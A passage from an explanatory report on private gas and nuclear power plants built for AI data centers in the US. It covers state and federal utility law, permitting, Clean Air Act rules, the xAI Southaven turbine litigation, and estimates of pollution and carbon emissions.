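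In June, Cleanview expected between 5 and 13 GW of on-site power to be running by the end of 2027. The low end already looks too cautious, since 4.9 GW was running by October 2026. SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028. That would be a very quick change, since SemiAnalysis reported at the end of 2025 that every major AI computing cluster except Musk's ran on grid power.

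### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

The largest project backed by the Trump administration is at and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. It began as part of a trade deal with Japan. In February 2026, the Commerce Department announced a 9.2 GW gas plant costing $33 billion. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, would operate it. PJM, the regional grid operator, hadn't heard of the plant before the announcement, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*.

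In March, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) added a 10 GW data center and $4.2 billion of transmission lines to the plan, and said that Japan would provide $33.3 billion for the gas plant. In August, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW of computing capacity at the data center, which SB Energy will build and own. Nvidia, which will supply the chips, agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

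Despite its size, the campus will be connected to the grid rather than run behind the meter. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 MW to open in 2028, largely on the existing network of the utility AEP, and says further growth will require new power plants "connected to the grid." PJM said in February that its studies for such a connection take roughly one to two years. OpenAI will rent a data center from an owner that is also developing the power plants, rather than build its own plant as Trump's phrase suggests.

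Much of the project is still undecided. SB Energy applied for permits for several data centers and power plants on a little over 1,000 acres of private land near the federal site, according to Forster (2026) in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. The administration planned to complete the federal permits in seven months, according to Heatmap News' *Scoop* (2026). In November, Ohio regulators were considering a first plant of 1.7 GW, less than a fifth of the planned total, Oil & Gas Watch reported in *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026). The county commissioners approved a non-binding outline agreement with SB Energy on November 18. The parties had finished it at 1:30 that morning, according to Salley (2026) in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*.

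*A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) reports that analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in a 9.2 GW plant. The turbine backlog is an obvious pitfall, since the plant would need 23 turbines of 400 MW each, or many more smaller ones.

### Amazon's plant in West Texas

Amazon's project in Pecos County, Texas, is much closer to what Trump described. A 7.5 GW gas plant will supply Amazon data centers directly, behind the meter. For months, public records did not clearly connect the plant to Amazon. The plant received its air permits in January 2026, and Amazon obtained construction permits in early August. Satellite images then showed crews clearing land at the site named in the air permits, and Cleanview confirmed the link with Amazon. Amazon spokesperson Margaret Callahan said the company would pay the full cost of the power (Webb, 2026,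 *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*).

About 30 miles to the west, the oil company Chevron is building a gas plant for a Microsoft data center. The two plants together could generate more than 10 GW, Fortune (2026) reported. Fortune also noted that Amazon already had its air and construction permits when the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, announced a pause in data center approvals.

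Amazon's plant appears to be GW Ranch, which the developer Pacifico Energy is building near Fort Stockton, the county seat. According to Industrial Info Resources, the first phase will have 21 Siemens turbines of 62 MW each, totaling about 1,300 MW, and a 500 MW battery. Pacifico plans to finish the turbines in 2028, before the first data center building opens later that year. More buildings will follow through 2030, and Pacifico plans to add about 5.3 GW more gas power.

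## Did companies need the president's permission?

Companies did not need President Trump's permission to build their own power plants. Federal law has left the regulation of private power plants largely to the states since 1935, and American factories were generating their own electricity decades before that. State and local authorities issue most of the permits for an ordinary gas plant. State law can also forbid a separate power company from selling electricity to a data center, and a president can't lift that ban by himself.

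### Who decides

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. The states regulate retail sales, in which the buyer uses it. They also decide where power plants may be built and what mix of plants to have. Texas has more control than other states because ERCOT's grid has so few links to them that most of FERC's rules don't apply to it.

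FERC restated this division of authority on December 18, 2025, in an order on co-located loads in PJM's territory. The order says states keep "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail sales, the siting of generators and the generation mix, according to *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a guide for developers by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The guide adds that developers will still have to deal with state franchise laws, which give utilities exclusive territories.

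The 1935 act generally keeps FERC from regulating power plants, and it also exempts lines that carry electricity "consumed wholly by the transmitter." A company that makes power, moves it across its own land and uses all of it fits that description.

State requirements vary. In Ohio, a siting board must approve any power plant of 50 MW or more. Elsewhere, a developer may need little more than local zoning approval and an air permit, which usually comes from a state agency. A project needs federal permits if it would fill wetlands, harm an endangered species, use federal land or require a new interstate gas pipeline. Every commercial nuclear reactor, however, needs a federal license.

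### How long companies have made their own power

In the early twentieth century, American factories generated most of the electricity they used. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit had its own powerhouse in the 1920s. Utilities then built larger plants that made power more cheaply, and most factories became their customers. Paper mills and oil refineries were among the main exceptions.

These companies often had trouble with the local utility, which could refuse to buy their surplus power or charge them heavily for backup power. Congress dealt with this in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which made utilities connect to certain private plants, buy their electricity and sell them backup power. To qualify, a plant had to either produce useful heat along with its electricity, or have a capacity of up to 80 MW and run mainly on renewable energy or waste. In 2005,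 Congress let utilities in competitive markets stop buying from larger qualifying plants.

Most of the new AI plants probably don't qualify under PURPA because they burn gas and a data center has little use for heat, although it could use some to drive its cooling equipment. But a company doesn't need PURPA to generate its own power. Self-generation was already legal and common when the law gave some private plants better terms with their utilities.

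PJM has had rules for customers with their own generators since 2004. According to Foley & Lardner, the rules let these customers subtract their own output from the peak demand that determines their transmission charges. In a December order, FERC found this arrangement too generous to large data centers, which could avoid most of the charges while still relying on the grid for backup.

### When a power plant becomes a utility

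Trump's remark that the companies are "gonna become like a utility" raises the legal question of whether they would be regulated as utilities. State laws generally define a public utility as a business that supplies electricity to the public. Such a business must follow the same kind of rules as Con Edison, and in many states nobody else may sell electricity in a utility's territory. Whether these rules apply to a private plant depends on who owns it and who buys the power.

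A company that owns its power plant and uses all the electricity doesn't sell any, so states generally don't treat it as a utility, however large the plant is. The company still needs construction and environmental permits.

Many AI companies would rather have a specialist build and run the plant, as Microsoft is doing with Chevron in West Texas. A specialist that sells electricity to the data center is making a retail sale, and states disagree about whether a single customer counts as "the public."

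In 1988, Florida's Supreme Court agreed with state regulators that selling electricity to even one customer makes a company a public utility. PW Ventures wanted to build a power plant at Pratt & Whitney's industrial complex in Palm Beach County and sell all the output to Pratt & Whitney. The court worried that developers would otherwise take the utilities' largest customers and leave everyone else to make up the lost revenue. Pratt & Whitney could have built the same plant for itself without becoming a utility.

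Iowa's Supreme Court took the opposite view in 2014. A company had offered to put solar panels on a city building in Dubuque and sell the power to the city. The court weighed eight factors, including whether the company had dedicated its equipment to public use, and concluded that the company was not a public utility.

A developer in a strict state can sometimes avoid the problem by leasing the plant to the data center and running it for a fee. The law then treats the data center as generating its own electricity. But lawyers have to structure the lease carefully, since regulators may still treat it as a sale of electricity.

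A plant that serves several unrelated data centers is much harder to keep outside utility law, because it sells electricity to more than one buyer and its lines may have to cross other people's land and public roads. In a state with monopoly territories, the developer usually needs a special exemption or the local utility's cooperation. Trump's comparison works best for this kind of plant, for which a company also has the greatest need for permission, but that permission has to come from the state.

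The obstacle is smaller where state law lets customers choose their electricity supplier, as in Ohio and most of Texas. A developer there can sell power to a customer, but the local utility generally keeps its monopoly on the wires.

### New state laws

Several states loosened these rules in 2025, before Trump's Davos speech and Fox Business interview. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks legislation, reports that Maryland, Ohio, Utah and West Virginia passed laws to encourage private power for large customers. New Hampshire also passed one.

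New Hampshire's HB 672, which Governor Kelly Ayotte signed on August 1, 2025, is the closest law to what Trump described. It lets power providers that stay off the grid and don't use public power lines build plants and sign contracts without oversight from the state's utilities commission, according to The Dartmouth's *New energy law deregulates off-grid energy providers* (2025). It also exempts them from the state's renewable energy standards. An expert named Berman told The Laconia Daily Sun that wide use of the law could be quite bad for the environment, and that it probably wouldn't affect household prices soon.

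Utah gives the existing utility the first chance to serve the customer. SB 132 covers customers that will need 100 MW or more within five years. According to Latitude Media's *Utah is taking a different approach to new data center load*, the utility, Rocky Mountain Power, has 90 days to work out whether it can supply them without significant investment. If it can't, the data center may find its own supply, with or without a grid connection. MultiState instead says this option opens if the customer and the utility don't reach an agreement within 90 days.

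West Virginia allows private supply in special districts. A 2022 law let some industrial sites buy renewable power from a plant behind the meter instead of from the local utility. According to Hogan Lovells' *West Virginia expands microgrid access for high impact data centers*, the 2025 law, HB 2014, extended this to "high impact data centers" and dropped the requirement that the power be renewable. The districts can hold several data centers on one small private grid, or microgrid, which solves the problem of serving more than one customer. The state Senate has since approved a bill that sets out how data centers and their gas-fired microgrids get certified and requires developers to study their water use, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV Senate Passes Bill for Gas-Powered Data Centers and Microgrids*.

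Ohio's HB 15, from May 2025, removes barriers to self-generation, whether the customer or a third party owns the plant. It also bans regulated utilities from owning power plants. Supporters see private plants as a way to keep the economy growing until new grid-connected plants are available, according to Bricker Graydon's *Ohio Passes Expansive Law to Promote Energy Generation*.

Texas's SB 6, also from 2025, tightened the rules for large customers that use the grid. It sets new conditions for connecting them and requires them to join a demand management program, as McWard (2026) told Vermont legislators on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures. For many existing power plants, the law also requires state approval before a new large customer can connect directly. A data center that builds a new plant and never joins the grid avoids most of these requirements. Maryland's SB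 937 also sets requirements for large customers that want to connect directly to a power plant.

MultiState reports that lawmakers in Idaho, Oklahoma and Texas considered bills in 2025 to open or encourage off-grid supply but did not pass them. Trump's statement to Kudlow didn't change the law in any of these states.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could override state monopolies, but the main bill on off-grid suppliers, the *DATA Act of 2026*, doesn't clearly do so. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on January 7. It would create a new kind of company, a "consumer-regulated electric utility," which could generate electricity and sell it at retail to new customers. The company and its customers would have to be physically separate from the public grid.

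In return, the supplier would be exempt from the Federal Power Act, federal reliability standards, PURPA and the rules for utility holding companies. It could also put its lines along public roads, and officials reviewing the lines could consider only how the supplier would restore the ground and respond to storms. If it connected to the grid, even for backup, it would lose the exemption immediately.

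The exemptions would matter less than they seem to, because FERC has little authority over an islanded plant that sells only to local users. The larger obstacle is state utility law, which the bill does not expressly override. Under the bill's definition, these suppliers "may sell electricity at retail," so a developer could argue that Congress meant to allow such sales in every state. State regulators would probably reply that Congress would have said so directly if it had meant to override state law.

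Representative Nick Begich of Alaska introduced an identical bill, *H.R. 8400* (2026), in the U.S. House on April 21. The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *DATA Act of 2026*, shows both versions still in committee. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

In February, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much stricter bill than Cotton's, which would make off-grid power easier to sell. Hawley's *GRID Act* (2026) would require data centers to get all their power, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid. The rule would take effect 180 days after enactment, with separate treatment for existing data centers.

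### What a president can do

A president can still help these projects by directing federal agencies to process permits faster, as Trump did for data centers and their power plants in a July 2025 executive order. A president can also offer federal land. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants that same month. In January 2025, a week before Trump took office, Joe Biden had already ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centers with new clean power.

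Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office. The Interior Department then announced that it would finish some environmental reviews in 14 days and the most detailed ones in about 28. These deadlines resemble the two weeks he later promised for gas and oil plants, but they apply only to projects that need the department's approval, which most private gas plants don't.

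The energy secretary can also use emergency powers under the Federal Power Act to order a power plant to run. The Trump administration has used them to keep old coal plants open past their planned closing dates. These powers don't give a developer a franchise, a building permit or the right to sell electricity in a utility's territory.

The executive branch has more freedom in how it interprets and enforces existing rules. In July 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency issued guidance that its acid rain program doesn't apply to islanded plants. The government also asked a court to dismiss a citizen suit, arguing that the suit threatened national and energy security. *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, warns that the guidance is narrow, that other air rules still apply, and that a later administration could reverse it.

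The energy secretary can also ask FERC to consider new rules, and did so in October 2025 for connecting large loads. But FERC's commissioners decide what to adopt, and they have no power over retail sales.

### Nuclear approval in three weeks

A company needs federal permission to build a power plant only if the plant is nuclear. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants that permission, and it has never approved a commercial power reactor in anything close to the three weeks Trump promised at Davos in January 2026.

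The NRC took almost four years to license the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, from an application in March 2008 to approval in February 2012. That is close to the four to five years that Roytburg gave as the historical range. Reviews have become faster since then. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a reactor in Wyoming, and NRC staff finished the safety review about 20 months later, in December 2025. But this review was for a construction permit, and TerraPower needs a separate license to operate the reactor.

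Trump's own policy also contradicts the promise. In May 2025, he ordered the NRC to set a deadline of no more than 18 months for deciding on applications to build and operate new reactors. That would be much faster than past reviews, but the limit is still about 26 times as long as the three weeks he promised.

When he made the promise, a company could not legally get a construction permit for an ordinary commercial reactor in three weeks. The Atomic Energy Act required the NRC to hold a hearing before issuing the permit, and to give 30 days' notice of the hearing.

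The Energy Department can authorize some reactors without NRC approval, mainly for research or at its own sites, and Trump has told it to do this more often. That could speed up a few projects on federal land, but a technology company generally can't use this process to put a commercial reactor beside its data center.

### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress eventually gave Trump some help in keeping his promises of quick approval. On December 3, 2026, he signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The law speeds up permits for projects such as power lines, gas pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews, and makes it harder for a later administration to withdraw a permit. Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026) reports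 that the House passed it by 249 votes to 176. The law changes four environmental statutes, including the Endangered Species Act, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026). Trump needed Congress for those changes because a president can tell agencies to work faster but can't amend statutes himself.

The law could help private plants indirectly, since most of them need gas pipelines. It may also give data centers a reason to leave the grid. According to Harder (2026), in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*, the version that senators unveiled in the fall would charge grid-connected data centers more of the costs they cause and let states require them to secure new power supplies. An unnamed technology industry official told Harder that this could push some developers off-grid. Kircher and Cha (2026), academics who opposed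 the bill, made the same prediction in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*. They warned that nothing in the bill would stop developers from switching to inefficient gas turbines.

The industry official and the bill's critics both assumed that a company could already choose to leave the grid. "Letting" fairly describes Trump's policy, since his administration welcomes private plants and has removed some federal obstacles. It is legally accurate only where a project needs something from the federal government, such as a reactor license, a wetlands permit or a lease on federal land. Nearly all the private plants now operating burn gas, and a company that builds a gas plant on its own land for its own use may need nothing from the president.

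## What pollution rules apply to these plants, and how much would they emit?

A private gas plant has to meet nearly all the same federal air pollution rules as a utility's gas plant, even if it never connects to the grid. The exception is the Acid Rain Program, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in July 2026 does not cover off-grid plants. If developers built every private plant they had announced by August, the plants would emit more than 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about a seventh of what American power plants emit now.

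A plant's effect on local air depends mostly on its pollution controls. Burning gas at high temperatures makes nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most of the NOx by adding ammonia to the exhaust and passing the mixture over a catalyst. In the summer of 2026, most of the turbines at xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, ran without SCR.

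### The permits a gas plant needs

States issue most Clean Air Act permits under EPA-approved plans. Before construction, a new plant goes through New Source Review, which is much stricter for a "major" source of pollution. According to *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026), which the Natural Resources Defense Council filed for eleven organizations, a plant is major if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons if it is a type listed in the law. Simple-cycle turbines fall under the 250-ton threshold. The calculation assumes that the plant runs at full output all year, unless its permit sets a lower limit.

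SCR can keep quite a large plant below the threshold. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that turbines without SCR at Southaven emit about 0.46 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour, compared with about 0.04 for those with it. At those rates, 56 MW of turbines without SCR would emit 250 tons a year, as much as about 650 MW with it. Carbon monoxide or another pollutant could still make the larger plant a major source.

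A major source has to use the best available control technology and show that it won't push the surrounding air over federal limits. Where the air already exceeds a limit, the plant has to meet the lowest achievable emission rate and obtain offsets, which are cuts in pollution from other sources. The permitting agency also has to consider alternative sites.

Smaller sources need only a minor-source permit, which is quicker to get. Data centers and their power suppliers often rely on these permits, Rives (2026) reported for S&P Global in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*. The EPA has proposed letting states decide whether to notify the public and hold hearings before issuing these permits. It was preparing the final rule at the end of August.

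Developers can sometimes stay under the threshold by applying for several minor permits at one site. In July 2026, three environmental groups gave notice that they intended to sue over two data center campuses in San Antonio, Texas, with two private gas plants and 151 backup diesel generators. According to WilmerHale, the groups argue that the developers should have counted the data centers and power plants as a single source. If the groups are right, the projects needed major-source permits, which require stricter controls and a public hearing.

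Once a major source is running, it also needs an operating permit under Title V of the Clean Air Act. This permit puts all the plant's air pollution requirements in one document, with rules for monitoring and reporting. New turbines must meet federal emission standards wherever they are, and separate standards cover hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde.

### The new turbine standards

The EPA published new emission standards for gas turbines on January 15, 2026. They require selective catalytic reduction (SCR) only for large turbines that run much of the time, according to the law firm Clark Hill's guide, *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). A data center can therefore install a gigawatt of small turbines without needing SCR under these standards, though New Source Review may still require it.

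The Biden administration had proposed requiring SCR much more widely. Reilly (2026) reported in *EPA scales back power plant standards amid AI push* that the EPA expected the proposal to cut NOx emissions by almost 2,700 tons in 2032, compared with up to about 300 tons under the final rule. The agency said SCR was not "cost-reasonable" for smaller plants but did not put a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air. The difference of roughly 2,400 tons is small for a national rule. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the Southaven turbines alone emit about 2,100 tons a year.

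The rule also created a category for temporary turbines, which may stay on a site for less than 24 months. The category covers turbines that burn up to 850 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 85 to 100 MW. That includes most models that data center developers use. A developer may not replace one temporary turbine with another to get around the permitting requirements.

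Some infrequently used turbines no longer need Title V permits, but Clark Hill doubts that they could meet a data center's needs. A bigger change could follow if the EPA treats portable turbines as nonroad engines, a category for mobile machinery that is exempt from New Source Review. The agency has suggested that they might qualify, but the current definition does not include turbines, so the EPA would have to adopt another rule first.

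### Building before the permit arrives

In May 2026, the EPA proposed letting companies start some construction before getting a major New Source Review permit. They could build offices, pour certain concrete pads, and install the wiring and pipes that bring utilities to the site. They would still need the permit before installing turbines or building foundations designed specifically for them. EPA (2026) argued that the existing rule delays work that causes no air pollution. The change was still a proposal when the comment period closed in late June.

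NRDC objected that the Clean Air Act requires a permit to construct a "major emitting facility," not just the parts of it that emit pollution. It also argued that early construction would undermine the review of alternative sites, because a company could spend millions of dollars on its preferred site before the agency decided whether a plant should go there. The proposal wouldn't exempt the finished plant from any emission limit. It would benefit data center developers by saving time, especially if the permit takes longer than the groundwork.

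### The Acid Rain Program

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990. Power plants in the program must have an allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide they emit, and the government limits the number of allowances. The program also limits nitrogen oxide emissions from coal plants. On July 16, 2026, the EPA said in a memorandum that the program does not cover plants with no connection to the public grid.

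Harvard EELP's *EPA Released Guidance Exempting "Islanded" Power Generation from Acid Rain Program* (2026) sets out the definitions behind the EPA's argument. The Acid Rain Program covers equipment that a utility uses to run a generator producing electricity for sale. A "utility" is anyone who sells electricity. A "generator" is a device that the owner had to report, or would have had to report, on the 1990 edition of an Energy Department survey called Form 860. The form defines an electric utility as an organization that supplies power "primarily for use by the public." The EPA concluded that the owner of an islanded plant would not have had to report its turbines, because the plant doesn't serve the public, and that the turbines are therefore not "generators" under the program.

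The memorandum's example is a planned plant of about 500 MW that would use simple-cycle turbines and piston engines to power only the data center next door, which a different company owns. EPA (2026) said in its announcement that islanded plants do not sell electricity, but a plant that supplies another company's data center normally does. So the exemption for a plant like this one has to be based on Form 860.

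In September, Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, and NRDC asked the EPA to withdraw the memorandum. Their letter, Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and "Islanded" Power Generation Facilities* (2026), says that neither the Clean Air Act nor its regulations contain such an exemption. The groups argue that the program borrows Form 860's definition of a generator but not its definition of an electric utility, which the form adopts only "for the purpose of this report." The program has its own, broader definition of a utility. Form 860 defines a generating unit as any connected set of machines that produces electricity, regardless of who uses the power.

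The EPA and Earthjustice disagree about what "required to be reported" means. The EPA looks at who had to file the form, while Earthjustice looks at what kind of machine counts as a generating unit. The EPA's reading gives "required" a clear meaning, but it also narrows a pollution law by using a definition written for a survey.

The exemption makes little difference to a gas plant's sulfur pollution, because pipeline gas contains very little sulfur. It has a larger effect on monitoring. Plants in the program must measure their emissions continuously and report them to the EPA, which publishes the hourly data. An islanded plant may not have to do this unless its permit or another rule requires it. The exemption would matter more for a plant that burned coal. Trump told Kudlow that some companies would use coal as a backup.

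The EPA warned that an off-grid plant may come under the program if it later connects to the grid. That could affect Meta's El Paso plant, which will probably connect after five years, and any company that tries to sell surplus power as Trump described. The memorandum is not a final decision about any particular plant, and states may have their own acid rain requirements.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

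The main legal test of these rules began with xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1. Representative Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote in a letter to Elon Musk that the site had at least 16 turbines with a capacity of 105 MW by June 12, 2024 (Pallone (2026)). The number of turbines eventually reached 35. The Shelby County Health Department treated them as exempt from permits.

In January 2025, xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines that it planned to keep, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned a flight over the site that spring, and thermal images showed 33 of the 35 turbines there giving off heat. The county approved the 15 permits in July 2025.

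For its second data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that the turbines would not need permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI says it relied on that decision, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The turbines are very large for mobile equipment. The plaintiffs say each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ motion raises questions about Clean Air Act citizen suits*.

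Mississippi issued a permit on March 10, 2026, for a permanent plant with 41 turbines (NAACP, 2026). All of them must have SCR. SELC appealed, arguing that the state should also have required offsets because the Memphis area fails the federal smog standard (SELC, 2026). Construction of the permanent plant fell behind, and xAI kept adding temporary turbines. By July, state regulators counted 69 temporary turbines totaling about 1,775 MW, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*).

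The NAACP, a civil rights organization represented by Earthjustice and SELC, sued xAI in April 2026 over the first 27 turbines, which xAI installed between August and December 2025. They could emit more than 1,700 tons of NOx and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines from running without permits, order the best available controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

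In June, the Justice Department moved to join the case and have it dismissed, raising the question of how far the federal government can go to protect an AI company from a pollution suit. The department argued that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. A Pentagon official said Grok, xAI's model, was one of only four proprietary models capable of supporting national-security work.

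Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case in October but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

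On October 30, Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She also rejected the company's argument that Clean Air Act suits by private groups are unconstitutional. The case can proceed, but the court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, but it relied on federal definitions that Mississippi had adopted, so it could influence courts in states that use the same ones.

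The company, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, has agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, according to Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. It said at the end of August that it had shut down 11 of them (Bennett (2026), *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). Removing the rest won't resolve the claim for past penalties.

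The site's need for power is still growing. Musk said in the fall that two more data centers would open there by the end of the year (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Residents have filed a separate suit over the noise (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*).

### The stop-work order in Georgia

In July 2026, Georgia regulators ordered VoltaGrid to stop installing gas generators beside a data center in Covington, southeast of Atlanta, because it had no air permit. VoltaGrid, which is also supplying Stargate Frontier, planned to use 33 generators totaling 90 MW at Covington until the data center could connect to the grid about a year later. The data center's developer, ServerFarm, had also installed 36 backup diesel generators without a permit.

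Regulators acted after a resident, Maurice Carter, photographed the site and local activists sent the state aerial images. Carter had looked into the project after the state posted a public notice about it. He told Rives that the EPA's proposal on minor-source permits could make such notices harder to get.

Local groups say the gas and diesel generators should need a single major-source permit, the same argument made in San Antonio. They also want the Georgia Public Service Commission to regulate VoltaGrid, which denies that it is a retail electricity supplier under state law. The commission scheduled a hearing for December 9. At the end of August, VoltaGrid was still waiting for its air permit, and the state was investigating both companies.

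### Measured pollution at Southaven

Two research teams have studied the air around the Southaven plant using TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide, one of the NOx gases, every hour during daylight. Qiang and colleagues compared the air within 5 kilometers of the turbines with air farther away, then compared that difference with the difference on the same days and hours in the previous two years. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half. Data from a second satellite showed that the increase was the most unusual among 656 American urban locations in any year since 2020.

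The timing and direction of the pollution suggest that the turbines caused it. The increase grew as xAI added turbines, and it extended downwind. Two other gas plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to explain it. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, and three-quarters are Black. The nearest recently active government monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometers away.

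The two teams disagree about how much NOx the plant emits. Qiang and colleagues estimated an average of 216 kilograms an hour from April to July, based on the models of turbine at the site and how often they ran. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used satellite measurements to calculate 870 kilograms an hour after February, about 19 times the 47 kilograms an hour that the permit for the permanent plant would allow.

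Evidence supports both figures. Tests of similar turbines elsewhere and records of how much gas the site received later in the summer support the lower one, but both checks assume that the Southaven turbines run as cleanly as the tested ones. The satellite method would detect turbines that run less cleanly, and Gauld and colleagues calibrated it against seven power plants with monitors on their stacks. Those plants are in remote areas, though, while Southaven is beside a large city with many other sources of NOx. Continuous monitors on the temporary turbines could settle the question, but Mississippi doesn't require them.

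Using their lower emissions figure, Qiang and colleagues estimate that the plant causes about 4.4 early deaths a year, valued at $49 million. More than 80% of them occur outside Mississippi, because fine particles form slowly as the pollution travels. A different air quality model gives 6.0 deaths, and more recent research on the risk from particles raises the original estimate to 8.5. None of these figures includes the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, such as childhood asthma, or the effects of smog. If Gauld and colleagues' higher emissions estimate is right, and deaths rise in proportion, the plant would cause about 18 early deaths a year instead of 4.4.

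Turbines without SCR produced 78% of the plant's electricity and 98% of its NOx. Per megawatt-hour, they emitted about two and a half times as much NOx as the regional grid plants that would otherwise have supplied the extra power, while the turbines with SCR emitted less than a quarter as much. A private plant can therefore be much better or much worse for local air than grid power.

Whether SCR is worth its cost depends on how long the turbine runs. Qiang and colleagues found that, over 30 years, fitting SCR to a new turbine prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost. Over a single temporary stay, the damage prevented is worth less than the cost. But the company that leases turbines to xAI spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts, so it expects to use them long after they leave Southaven. Judging each stay separately can make SCR look uneconomic at every site, even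 if the same turbine pollutes for decades.

The evidence from Memphis is less clear. University of Tennessee researchers found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near Colossus 1 rose about 79%, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis*. But a nearby utility plant was also running more at the time. In separate modeling based on the company's reported emissions, the turbines added very little pollution in two neighborhoods.

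### Carbon dioxide

The 97 GW of private generation in Cleanview's August count would emit more than 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, even with "very conservative assumptions," according to an August estimate by Agence France-Presse, published in the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. That equals the emissions of more than 46 million gasoline cars.

The estimate is reasonable. Running 97 GW nonstop for a year would produce about 850 TWh. Simple-cycle turbines typically emit about half a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the total would be about 425 million tons. The plants would not run nonstop, since some generators are spares and data centers rarely draw all the power they reserve. If the plants averaged half their capacity, they would emit about 212 million tons, close to the published figure.

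Many of these plants may never be built. The 20.7 GW that was operating or under construction in October would emit about 45 million tons a year under the same assumptions.

A plant's carbon dioxide emissions depend considerably on its type of generator, because some types burn more gas per megawatt-hour than others. Burning one million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas produces about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The table uses typical fuel rates for turbines and, for piston engines, the rate from the earlier 1 GW campus example.

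| Source of electricity | Gas used per megawatt-hour | Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | 6.5 MMBtu | 0.34 tons |
| Piston engines | 8.6 MMBtu | 0.46 tons |
| Simple-cycle turbines | 9.5 MMBtu | 0.50 tons |
| Average American grid | – | About 0.35 tons |

A combined-cycle plant emits about as much per megawatt-hour as the average grid, which also includes coal, nuclear, wind and solar power. A simple-cycle plant emits over 40% more. These figures leave out methane leaks from wells and pipelines. Those leaks narrow gas's climate advantage over coal, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026).

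A private plant's added emissions depend on how the local utility would otherwise have supplied the new data center, so the grid average is not always the right comparison. If the utility would have built a combined-cycle gas plant, a private plant of the same kind adds little carbon dioxide, while a private simple-cycle plant would emit nearly 50% more. The extra emissions would be much larger if the alternative were new wind, solar or nuclear power.

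## Can the companies sell leftover power into the grid?

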